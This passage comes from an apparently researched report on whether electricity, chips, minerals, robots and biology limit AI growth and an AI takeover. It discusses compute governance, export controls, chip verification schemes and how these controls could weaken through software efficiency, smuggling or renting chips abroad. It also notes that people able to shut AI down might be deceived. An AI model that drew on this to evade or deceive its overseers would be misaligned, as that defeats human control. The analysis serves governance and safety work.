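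Binder then estimates how short the payback time could become. Ordinary solar panels have to survive outdoors for 25 years, so most of their weight protects them. If the power supply doubles every few months, a panel needs to last only about a year. His design is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line included, the system would generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. Once he also accounts for the factories that make the film, construction times and transport, he estimates that the power supply could double in somewhere between ten days and a month.

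That doesn't mean the whole economy could double in a month. With current production methods, even free energy would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, because they have longer supply chains. The solar design is also untested. It relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and on a battery catalyst that would have to last a year but that researchers have run only for hundreds of hours. Still, the design shows that physics allows much faster growth than today's solar farms do, which is a problem for critics who appeal to physical limits in general.

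### How many robots could people build?

The industrial explosion can't start without many robots, and people will have to build the first few million. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how long that would take. It assumes that ordinary engineers and factory workers do the work, and excludes robots that build robots.

Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and production was doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it starts from almost nothing. Industrial robot arms are a much older business. Manufacturers made about 570,000 of them a year, and production took eight years to double.

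They used wartime production to estimate what a sudden rise in demand might do. American production of fighter planes was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year until the Second World War raised that factor to 2.8. Across their most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor rose to between 1.4 and 2.2 times its earlier level. A similar boost would let established kinds of robot double in 10 to 16 months, close to what Binder calculates by a completely different method. The agreement is encouraging but gives only partial support, because wartime governments could order car factories to make tanks.

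Denain and Rivière also looked for parts that might run short. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints that trade a motor's speed for force. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoid robots, manufacturers could make only about 500,000 of these robots a year. Building a factory takes at least six to nine months in China and usually more than two years in the West.

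Denain and Rivière think that if demand took off at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They think more than 15 million would take unusual luck. The million robots a month in *AI 2027*, or 12 million a year, would be above their plausible range but below the level that requires unusual luck, so that part of the scenario is optimistic but not absurd.

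If each robot replaced four workers, as Binder assumes, ten million robots could do the work of 40 million people, roughly the number Cotra suspects AI needs. But this calculation holds only if the robots could do all of those jobs and seldom broke down, which Lee doubts.

### Can AI run any machine?

Binder assumes that AI able to do every remote office job could also control a robot. Some remote jobs, such as animation and mechanical engineering, require a good sense of space and movement. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through robots. So robot hardware can do skilled work when something intelligent controls it.

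This is good evidence about strength and precision but weaker evidence about cost and reliability, because technicians maintain surgical robots, which don't have to work in a mine for a year. Robot control also remains an unsolved problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person", though they expect rapid improvement.

Economic models give very different answers if they assume that physical work is much harder for AI than cognitive work. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that reasoning is easier for computers than the movements any toddler can make. In the main numerical example of *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), AI takes over physical work after about 92 years, long after it has taken over cognitive work.

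The example's 92-year gap between automated thinking and automated labour depends almost entirely on how fast computing power grows. Computing power has to increase 100-million-fold, and the example has it growing 20% a year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year instead, as sales of AI chips now do, the gap would be about 20 years. But nobody could keep up that pace for that long without something like an industrial explosion to build the chips. The model shows that a long gap is possible, but gives little indication of how long it will be.

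### The work that is left over

Even if robots can do most tasks, some may remain hard to automate. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) argues that such "weak links" limit explosive growth. For example, a factory with unlimited robots but too few inspectors can produce only as much as the inspectors approve.

Binder replies that the people who lose their jobs to robots can do the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and he expects AI to have mastered the last tasks by then. Thorstad's bottleneck formula uses the same arithmetic, but Thorstad emphasises that growth is limited, while Binder emphasises how much growth is possible before the limit. Binder's emphasis seems better suited to the question of AI takeover, because an economy growing 20-fold would change the balance of power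 long before it reached the limit.

His reply works less well if the remaining tasks need rare skills, because a laid-off cashier can't quickly become a chip engineer. The tasks may also be scattered over thousands of remote sites, as Lee points out.

Because the input-output tables treat everything an industry makes as interchangeable, they can also hide a bottleneck, such as a shortage of one vital machine, while the industry as a whole grows. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suspects that advanced chips are such a bottleneck, because their production is very complex and equipment takes a long time to arrive. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the total and that older kinds of chip would be easier to mass-produce, but he admits he hasn't investigated chips in detail. Until somebody does, his one-year figure is better evidence about steel and machinery than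 about the AI systems that would direct them.

### Will the ore and the oil run out?

Ecological critics will probably object that rapid growth would use up the best deposits within a few years. Binder agrees that mining would get more expensive but thinks this would barely matter, because mining is only about 1% of output. Growth did slow noticeably in the two-industry example when the energy industry needed twice as much equipment, but energy made up more than a quarter of that economy.

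*The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* finds that iron and aluminium are abundant and that copper is the most worrying metal. Almost all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the economy's equipment means mining about as much again. Copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per tonne of metal in an economy five times today's size, and more than three times as much in one ten times today's size. Below a grade of roughly 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate grains in the rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Manufacturers would probably switch to aluminium before mines reached such low grades, as builders of power lines already have.

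Oil is a harder limit. Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil. Growth could continue on other fuels or on electricity, but switching away from fossil fuels with today's technology would put the doubling time closer to two years than one.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that a shortage of ore would stop robots from multiplying, at least for the first few doublings. But they include only costs to the machine economy, not the damage to forests, rivers and people who live near the mines. An economy that doubled its mining every year or two would do that damage far faster than anything ecological critics now complain about.

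### Who would let it happen?

Growth this fast also needs somebody to keep reinvesting. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) argues that automation becomes self-sustaining when the savings from machines' earnings are enough to pay for the next round of automation, whatever level the technology has reached.

Production for consumers should slow once they have enough, and a sceptic in the discussion of Binder's work asked who would want to buy a car every other day. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. After that, governments are the most likely customers. A country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, and an arms race has no natural point at which both sides have enough.

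Binder expects regulation to slow an industrial explosion but not stop it, because any state or country that bans the robots will fall behind as its neighbours get rich. He also calculates in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2* that a small investment could start the explosion. If investors put 13% of national income into an automated sector that reinvested everything it produced, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1%, it would still double in about twelve, because compound growth soon outweighs the size of the initial investment.

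That argument is strongest once several countries can make every part of a robot and its chips. Before then, a country that wants to ignore a ban has to import what it can't make, and a few suppliers could refuse to sell. Growth is also slowest in the early years, so governments would have some time to act.

### Possible or likely?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, makes a short objection that applies to all these calculations. He accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible, but thinks the analysis provides very little evidence about how likely one is. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million, but gives no argument for that number.

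Binder's tables don't show how likely it is that robots will be able to do nearly all physical work, or that their owners and governments would then let them multiply freely. If the first had a 40% chance of happening by 2045 and the second a 50% chance of following, the chance of an industrial explosion soon afterwards would be about 20%. Binder more or less concedes this limit in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, where he writes that economists who forecast slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. He adds that this prediction may be right, but that it is "a claim about technology rather than economics".

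Someone can think explosive growth is plausible without expecting it soon. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none of them decisive. They concluded that AI able to replace human labour broadly could plausibly make the economy grow ten times as fast, but warned against high confidence. Two years later they told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that such AI was about three decades away, even though they were founding a company to automate all work. Besiroglu also called the idea of an intelligence explosion misleading and compared it to describing the Industrial Revolution as a "horsepower explosion", because much more than raw power changed.

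Their thirty-year forecast predates the rapid gains of 2026 in mathematics and AI research. Those gains make the forecast look too long for cognitive work, but they are much weaker evidence about robots. Denain and Rivière report that most people who buy humanoid robots today want them for research or marketing, because few can yet do much useful work. Regular orders from factories that expect a robot to earn back its price would be the clearest early evidence that the doubling times Binder, Davidson and Hadshar calculated had begun to apply.

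## Whether electricity, chips and minerals limit AI, and who can use those limits

Factories that double every year have been forecast but do not yet exist. As of late 2026, the AI industry buys its electricity, chips and metals from companies run by people, and it competes with other buyers for these supplies. A shortage could make AI more expensive, delay it or stop it. Which of these happens also matters to anyone who hopes to control AI, because a supplier has little power over a customer who can pay more and buy elsewhere.

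### Electricity takes time rather than money

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while world use rose 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Use by data centres that specialise in AI rose 50%. Even so, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026) the IEA kept its forecast for 2030 close to the one in its 2025 report, *Energy and AI*. It expects data centres' electricity use to nearly double by 2030, which would take about 53 gigawatts of continuous extra supply, roughly the output of 53 large reactors.

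AI companies can easily afford the electricity. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion and its power capacity at about 1.1 gigawatts. Running at full power, it would use about $770 million worth of electricity a year at eight cents a kilowatt-hour. If the chips and buildings last five years on average, they cost $7 billion a year. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the total cost by only about 10%.

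But even developers with enough money have to wait for a grid connection. The IEA says that planning systems are struggling with the number of applications, and that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Developers who build their own gas plants face the same queue for turbines, and they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses, partly because AI servers can change their demand by more than half within a second. Colossus 2, which Epoch AI ranked as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, has an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. A site that size would need at least 1.2 gigawatts of turbines, and perhaps more than 1.6. Only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects that the IEA tracks in the United States have started clearing land or building.

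Local opposition adds to the delays. People who live near proposed sites worry about electricity bills and the environment, and the IEA finds that their resistance is growing. It also finds that data centres need not raise prices, because where there are spare power plants, a large, steady customer can help cover the fixed costs. Opponents can stop a particular site, but so far they have had much less effect on how much gets built overall. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

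The IEA expects the bottlenecks to make very fast growth less likely before 2030 and sees a chance of higher growth afterwards, once new factories for turbines and electrical equipment have opened. This forecast fits a delay better than a ceiling, which would get harder to raise as companies spent more on raising it.

### Chips depend on fewer companies

In January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard unit of comparison, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The computing power that companies add each quarter is still rising, but growth has slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, to about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these could reflect chance or a lull before Nvidia's next generation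 of chips.

This growth is hard to reconcile with the forecast for electricity. The IEA expects AI data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, which is growth of about 25% a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year within that forecast, chips would have to double the computing they do per unit of electricity every year. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey estimated that this efficiency doubled about every 19 months over the six decades to 2009. So either chip sales will probably slow down, or AI will need much more electricity than the IEA expects, and the wait for grid connections will then start to hold back chip sales.

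The bottlenecks at TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers depend on others further up the supply chain. ASML, for instance, buys the mirrors for its chip-printing machines from a single German company, Zeiss. A shortage at any step holds up the whole chip. AI companies can outbid phone makers for memory, which moves the shortage to phones, but they can't buy more memory than existing factories can make.

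The helium shortage of 2026 was a much easier problem than losing access to TSMC's processors or ASML's machines would be. Chipmakers could buy helium from other sellers, and the chip sales that Epoch AI tracks show no clear break. No other company sells processors or machines of comparable quality to TSMC's and ASML's, so a war in Taiwan would be a far greater setback for AI than the closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

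Money may run short before any material does. The IEA counted more than $400 billion of investment by five technology companies in 2025 and expected it to rise a further 75% in 2026, to about $700 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June that such spending was on course to exceed the companies' cash from operations by the third quarter. The companies increasingly need lenders and shareholders who believe AI will be profitable.

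Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, builds a theory around this dependence. Investors pay for infrastructure, the infrastructure makes AI capable, and capable AI may make the economy more productive. If it doesn't, or does so too slowly, investors could stop paying even while chips were plentiful. Herrera doesn't estimate how likely that is. A crash would probably slow AI for several years, but the data centres would remain. After the dot-com crash of 2000, other companies bought fibre-optic cables cheaply and used them.

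### Minerals: common in the ground, scarce at the refinery

Copper gradually becomes more expensive to produce as ore grades fall, but a government that controls the refining of a metal can cause a shortage within weeks, even if the metal is common.

Gallium, for example, is more abundant in the Earth's crust than lead, but refiners extract it mostly as a by-product of aluminium production. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to the US Geological Survey. Manufacturers use it in power electronics, the components that convert electricity for a rack of servers. These components matter more as racks get denser. The IEA expects that by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator will draw as much power as 65 households do at their peak.

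China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban in November 2025. The IEA reported in April 2026 that trade restrictions had also affected the batteries that smooth data centres' electricity demand. None of this stopped AI chip sales from growing. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies drove them out of the market in the 2010s, so other countries could produce it again if they were willing to pay and wait. China could do serious damage by withholding gallium in a sudden crisis, but its hold on the supply would weaken over several years, and each restriction gives other countries a reason to build refineries.

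Countries that only mine the ore have even less power. Chile mines more copper than any other country, yet Herrera cites it as a country that may adopt AI widely without controlling the finance or infrastructure behind it. If Chile refused to sell copper to AI companies, they could buy it elsewhere or buy equipment that already contained it.

### Do automated researchers have to wait for chips?

A chip shortage could also limit AI by slowing the research that improves it. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, made this argument in an interview for the podcast *No Priors*. InternetUA's *Суперінтелект впирається у фізичний світ* (2026) ("Superintelligence runs up against the physical world") summarised the interview in November.

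McGrew criticizes a calculation like Thorstad's bottleneck formula, in which automating half of researchers' work doubles the speed of research and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred. He calls this plainly wrong because researchers aren't the scarce resource. He says that when he led research at OpenAI in 2024, progress depended less on the number of engineers than on how many chips were available, where they were and how well the network connected them.

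He thinks companies now get about 35% of the discoveries they could ideally get out of their chips. Full automation might raise that to 90%, an improvement he compares to the step from GPT-4o to o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. On these figures, research would become about 2.6 times as productive (90/35). Perfect use of the chips would make it 2.9 times as productive (100/35), and any further gain would require more chips.

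McGrew has a commercial interest in physical bottlenecks because he now runs Arda, which automates factories. *OpenAI's former research chief launches Arda at a $1.5bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $232 million. But he also knows first-hand what held up research at a leading company. He does not think the limit is permanent, since he expects factories that build more factories to remove it eventually.

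#### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before seems at first to contradict him. Its team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Its main measure was an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

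*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. When METR included other developers' models in the index, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR may have underestimated how fast Anthropic was improving earlier, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

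A twofold speed-up is compatible with McGrew's argument, because his figures allow for a one-off gain of 2.6. METR's result is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips would stop automated research from having much effect. We can't yet tell from it whether the gain will level off.

#### How much work does it take to double progress?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping AI research. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. In her model, AI's abilities depend on the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If overall progress doubles while training power grows at its old rate, all the extra progress must come from software, so software progress must more than double. She settles on a factor of two to three because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of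 it are uncertain.

Better software in turn requires both work and experiments. Cotra starts from the simplest assumption, that the two matter equally:

software progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same chips, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because the easiest improvements have already been made. Anthropic's employees informally estimate around 12. If these estimates are right, Anthropic needs about ten times the labour to double its progress, which suggests that chips already limit research a good deal.

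In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, chips get more of the credit. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. He uses the formula

software progress = labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

and concludes that AI's help accounts for less than half of the speed-up. A rough check gives a similar answer. If labour and chips both increase by the same factor, labour is responsible for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. But Tadepalli infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives. METR had planned a related check, on how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety work and improving its models' capabilities, and Anthropic dropped it partway through.

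Tadepalli and McGrew disagree about the future because their versions of the formula have different shapes. With a fixed number of chips, Tadepalli's version makes software progress 3.5 times as fast if labour increases tenfold, 13 times as fast if it increases a hundredfold, and 45 times as fast if it increases a thousandfold. In McGrew's version, progress never exceeds 2.9 times its original pace, however much labour increases. The two versions give roughly the same results for the present, so today's evidence can't show which is right. If software progress went well beyond three times its old pace without a matching increase in research chips, McGrew's ceiling would be wrong.

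Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses a reason he might be right. Some of the most important inventions in AI, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models), bring benefits only at large scale. A thousand automated researchers with a few chips each might test such an idea, see no benefit and abandon it. More researchers wouldn't help, because the test needs a large data centre.

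Even McGrew's ceiling would rise as companies bought more chips. Under that ceiling, the speed of AI research would depend on how fast chips were produced, so whoever controlled the chip supply would have a good deal of control over AI research.

### Using the limits as controls

Risk researchers noticed that possibility early. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues set out the case for compute governance, the use of AI's need for computing power ("compute") to oversee and steer it. They argued that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms for four reasons:

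- Large users are hard to hide. Advanced AI takes many thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and the IEA already tracks AI data centres by satellite.
- A seller can refuse to supply chips, and a chip in one building can't also be in another. Anyone who steals a model, by contrast, can copy it without limit.
- Officials can count chips and measure what they do. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 50 times as many.
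- Very few companies make the best chips, and not many more own them. Five American companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Governments could use these features to find out who is building powerful AI, direct chips towards some uses and away from others, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them. Sastry and his co-authors also warned that compute governance could invade privacy and concentrate power in whoever ran it, and advised against regulating small amounts of compute.

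#### From export bans to rented chips

The United States had already begun to restrict the supply in October 2022, when it stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. Nvidia responded with versions slowed just enough to comply, and a year later the government tightened the limits to cover those too. In December 2025, however, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers.

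These rules depended on where a chip went, so a Chinese company could get round them by renting time on Nvidia chips in, say, Malaysia and training its model over the internet. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that also depends on who uses the chips. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

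The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. Such a delay would matter to Moonshot's competitors but would do less for safety, since American companies would keep building more powerful models in the meantime.

Export controls mainly serve national rivalry. A restriction meant to keep one country ahead may make the other less willing to sign an agreement later and encourage it to build its own chip industry. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises the goal of a RAND strategy as securing American advantage while making sure that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence with some control over its future. Among other things, the strategy recommends finding out who has compute, at home and abroad, and developing technology to verify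 possible agreements.

#### How inspectors could check an agreement

If the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size, neither would trust the other's word, but inspectors could check the chips. In a 2023 proposal by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the whole training run. Inspectors would pick some chips, compare their snapshots with the record, and rerun small parts of the training to confirm the record was accurate.

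They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's registered chips and inspectors examined n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips the chance is about 95%. But the calculation applies only to chips on the register, so inspectors would also need to know where every chip went after it left the factory.

Signal delays can help show where a chip is, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of Singapore. The chip would need a secret key that nobody could copy to another machine, and building that protection into millions of chips is harder than calculating the distance.

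A limit on research compute, which Tadepalli's analysis favours, would be harder to enforce than a limit on chip sales because the same chips can answer customers' questions and run experiments on the same day. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures. That would be a useful start, but companies could end the monitoring whenever they chose because the scheme is voluntary.

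### How the controls could weaken

Better software is probably the biggest threat to compute governance. If it cuts the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, building a model as capable as Grok 4 would fall below the European threshold of 10²⁵ calculations in about three and a half years. If software improved twice as fast, that would take less than two years. The acceleration that METR measured would therefore give regulators less time to act and leave fewer capable models above the threshold.

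Regulators could lower the threshold, but they would then have to watch more and more companies, and eventually universities and hobbyists. Compute governance can remain effective for longer at slowing down the most advanced systems, which will probably always use the most chips. That would give society time to prepare before everyone else could build the same systems.

Controls on chip sales also become less effective when growth in total compute slows. While compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips from the past twelve months make up about 60% of it, so a halt to sales would quickly change what companies could do. If growth fell to 20% a year, new chips would make up only about 17%. Forethought's researchers point out that AI that improved itself through software alone, on existing chips, would improve faster and be harder to govern than AI that needed new factories. A government that controlled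 only sales would then have no way to intervene.

Smuggling and new manufacturers weaken control over chips more slowly. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Huawei already designs its own AI chips, though China's factories still lack ASML's best chipmaking machines. If robots make it much cheaper to build a chip industry, more countries will be able to do without TSMC.

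Controls do nothing unless someone decides to use them. The Netherlands could stop the export of ASML's machines, but it has to consider its economy and its allies. Five technology companies could refuse to rent compute for dangerous work, but they are also among the most eager to see AI grow. In an AI takeover, the people who could turn the systems off might be deceived or might depend on those systems.

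### Which preconditions compute governance leaves out

AI risk researchers have worked out who makes chips, how to count them and how a treaty might verify their use, because they thought AI's physical dependence could help prevent a takeover. A general charge of neglect is hard to reconcile with this work.

These researchers are much less interested in the other preconditions. They discuss electricity mainly as a way to detect hidden data centres, and they hardly mention minerals. A chip register would record the arrival of a thousand processors in Memphis but not the air pollution from the turbines beside them. No one proposes using data workers' labour to control AI, perhaps because existing models would keep running without it.

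Compute governance also depends on stable societies, which in turn depend on living systems. It requires customs officers who can't be bribed and inspectors who can travel. Researchers have studied far more closely how a cheating government might hide its chips than how an honest but overwhelmed one might lose track of them.

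## What biology adds: bodies, fast-growing organisms and the living environment

Living systems matter to AI safety in several ways besides providing food for inspectors and customs officers. Robots can't yet match human hands. Bacteria and insects copy themselves faster than any factory could, which some risk researchers take as a hint of what machines might do. Experiments on cells and patients take time, no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. Machines also may not need the habitable planet that people depend on.

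### Hands, touch and healing

In August 2026, two humanoid robots beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record and then crashed into a padded wall, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Sprinting is much easier for a machine than picking up a match.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, attributes humanoid robots' difficulty with dexterity to their lack of a humanlike sense of touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a Swedish experiment in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. She fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long when her fingertips were numbed.

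Brooks's main argument is that robots lack data on touch. AI learned to handle speech, images and text only after engineers had spent decades finding good ways to record and transmit them. Nobody can yet record touch and play it back. Tesla and Figure train their humanoid robots on videos of people's hands, which don't record the forces the hands apply. In September 2025, Brooks wrote that he expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity. His own company makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he competes with the humanoid companies for investors, but readers can check his evidence.

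An early test of the argument came from a list of 15 everyday tasks that Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, published in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. He chose tasks that he thought would require new techniques. Within months the company Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its robots used a key and spread peanut butter with simple grippers and cameras, but no force sensors. A camera on the wrist shows how the rubber fingers and the object bend, and the model infers the force from that. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six.

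Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52%. But most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data, and a model without earlier training on robot data failed every task. The robot's body was the obstacle in just two of the hardest tasks. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. This supports Cotra's view that robots' "brains" limit them more than their bodies do.

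Binder agrees with Cotra. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 5*, he estimates that more than half of the tasks in an economy devoted to making more machines would be unnecessary or could be done remotely. Another 14% would consist of operating vehicles or reading instruments. Only a third would require movement and manual skill, and half of that manual work would take place in factories, where engineers can arrange everything to suit a robot. Binder also points to people who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and almost no sense of touch.

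Robot hands are weaker than human ones. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* reports that NASA's Robonaut 2 hand can carry 9 kilograms, while an average man's can lift 20. Weak hands matter less in a factory, since some industrial arms lift more than two tonnes and can have a tool bolted on in place of a hand.

Brooks and Binder both cite experiments with numbed fingertips. Brooks emphasises how clumsy people become, while Binder emphasises that they can still complete the task. Slowness alone may not matter much. Rivière and Denain (2026) found in *Where Autonomy Works* that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but can work 20 hours a day. A robot that takes four times as long as a person and works 140 hours a week does as much as a person does in 35 hours.

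Unreliability is a bigger problem. Rivière and Denain found that most robots that handle objects were still in the laboratory, mainly because a robot trained on one lock or one table often fails on another. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug in flexible cables at human speed with 99% reliability. At that rate, a robot that had to make 50 such connections would get them all right only about 60% of the time, so something has to notice and correct the mistakes. Furniture assembly is much further off. In the closest attempt, a robot held the planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

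Buyers are cautious for the same reason. Wang (2026), in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof*, reports that competition between Chinese suppliers is driving down the price of robot hands, but that nobody has proved the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoid robots in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). If those robots earn a profit, Brooks's forecast will have been too pessimistic.

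Lee raises a different difficulty in his debate with Cotra. Steel and plastic may never do some things that flesh does, such as heal after a cut. Similarly, aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and can land on a branch.

Machines can often do without the ability to heal. Binder expects robots to replace broken parts and repair the old ones on a workbench, as airlines and data centres already do. But these repairs depend on spare parts and the industry that makes them, whereas a cut finger heals with only food and time. Because self-sufficient AI would need factories and animals don't, it would be vulnerable to anything that shut those factories down.

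Binder and Cotra have the stronger argument about manual dexterity. Binder guesses that today's machines couldn't do a few per cent of tasks even with excellent control, especially threading floppy cables and working by feel in places no camera can see. People would have to do that work for some years. The need for human dexterity is therefore an obstacle in the near future to an AI takeover that depends on robots, but it isn't a safeguard to rely on for decades.

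### What fast-growing organisms prove

Some bacteria double in number within hours, fruit flies within days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought uses these figures to estimate how fast an industrial explosion might eventually become. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Organisms are physical systems, so whatever they do is physically possible.
2. Some animals with brains and complicated bodies can double in number within days or weeks.
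3. Small things are quicker to build than large ones, partly because they have more surface for each gram of weight and so can absorb material faster.
4. Therefore, advanced AI might one day design small machines that double just as quickly and can build larger ones.

According to the note, flies and rats are better examples than bacteria because bacteria may be too simple to build anything complicated. Rats also show that size matters less than the third step suggests. A rat is about 200,000 times as long as a bacterium, so if a bacterium doubled in an hour and doubling time rose in proportion to length, rats would take more than 20 years to double. They double in weeks because lungs, guts and blood vessels give them a huge internal surface.

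Epoch AI accepts the comparison with flies as proof that physical things can double very fast, but calls it weak evidence about AI. Anyone can choose the comparison that suits them, and a sceptic could choose car factories instead.

One reason for caution is that rats eat grain that plants have already made from air, water and sunlight, so a growing rat population doesn't have to build its own farms. A machine economy would have to double its mines and power stations as well as its robots. In a comment on Forethought's note, a reader suggests duckweed, a tiny floating plant, as a better example. Duckweed collects its own solar energy and can still double in days.

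But duckweed needs water that already contains the right minerals, and it produces only more duckweed. A maximum growth rate is also a poor guide to how long the growth can last. One square metre of duckweed would cover the planet in 14 weeks if it kept doubling every two days, but it stops spreading once it has covered its pond.

Even bacteria spend much of their time copying the equipment they use to grow. Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* lists ribosomes, the bulky structures that build a cell's proteins, among the limits on how fast cells divide. Using such growth in industry is even harder. Grow by Ginkgo, a biotechnology company's magazine, describes the difficulty of getting from organisms that make useful materials in a laboratory to products people can buy.

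Cotra nevertheless thinks AI might become self-sufficient before it has enough robots, by directing people in laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find some such method, but that it could take decades. Physics allows doubling in days, since some organisms do it. That doesn't settle the disagreement, because evolution took billions of years to produce those organisms and nobody knows how long a designer would need.

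### The dispute over molecular machines

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed a more ambitious version in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined "assemblers", invisibly small machines that would place reactive molecules precisely and so build almost anything, including more assemblers.

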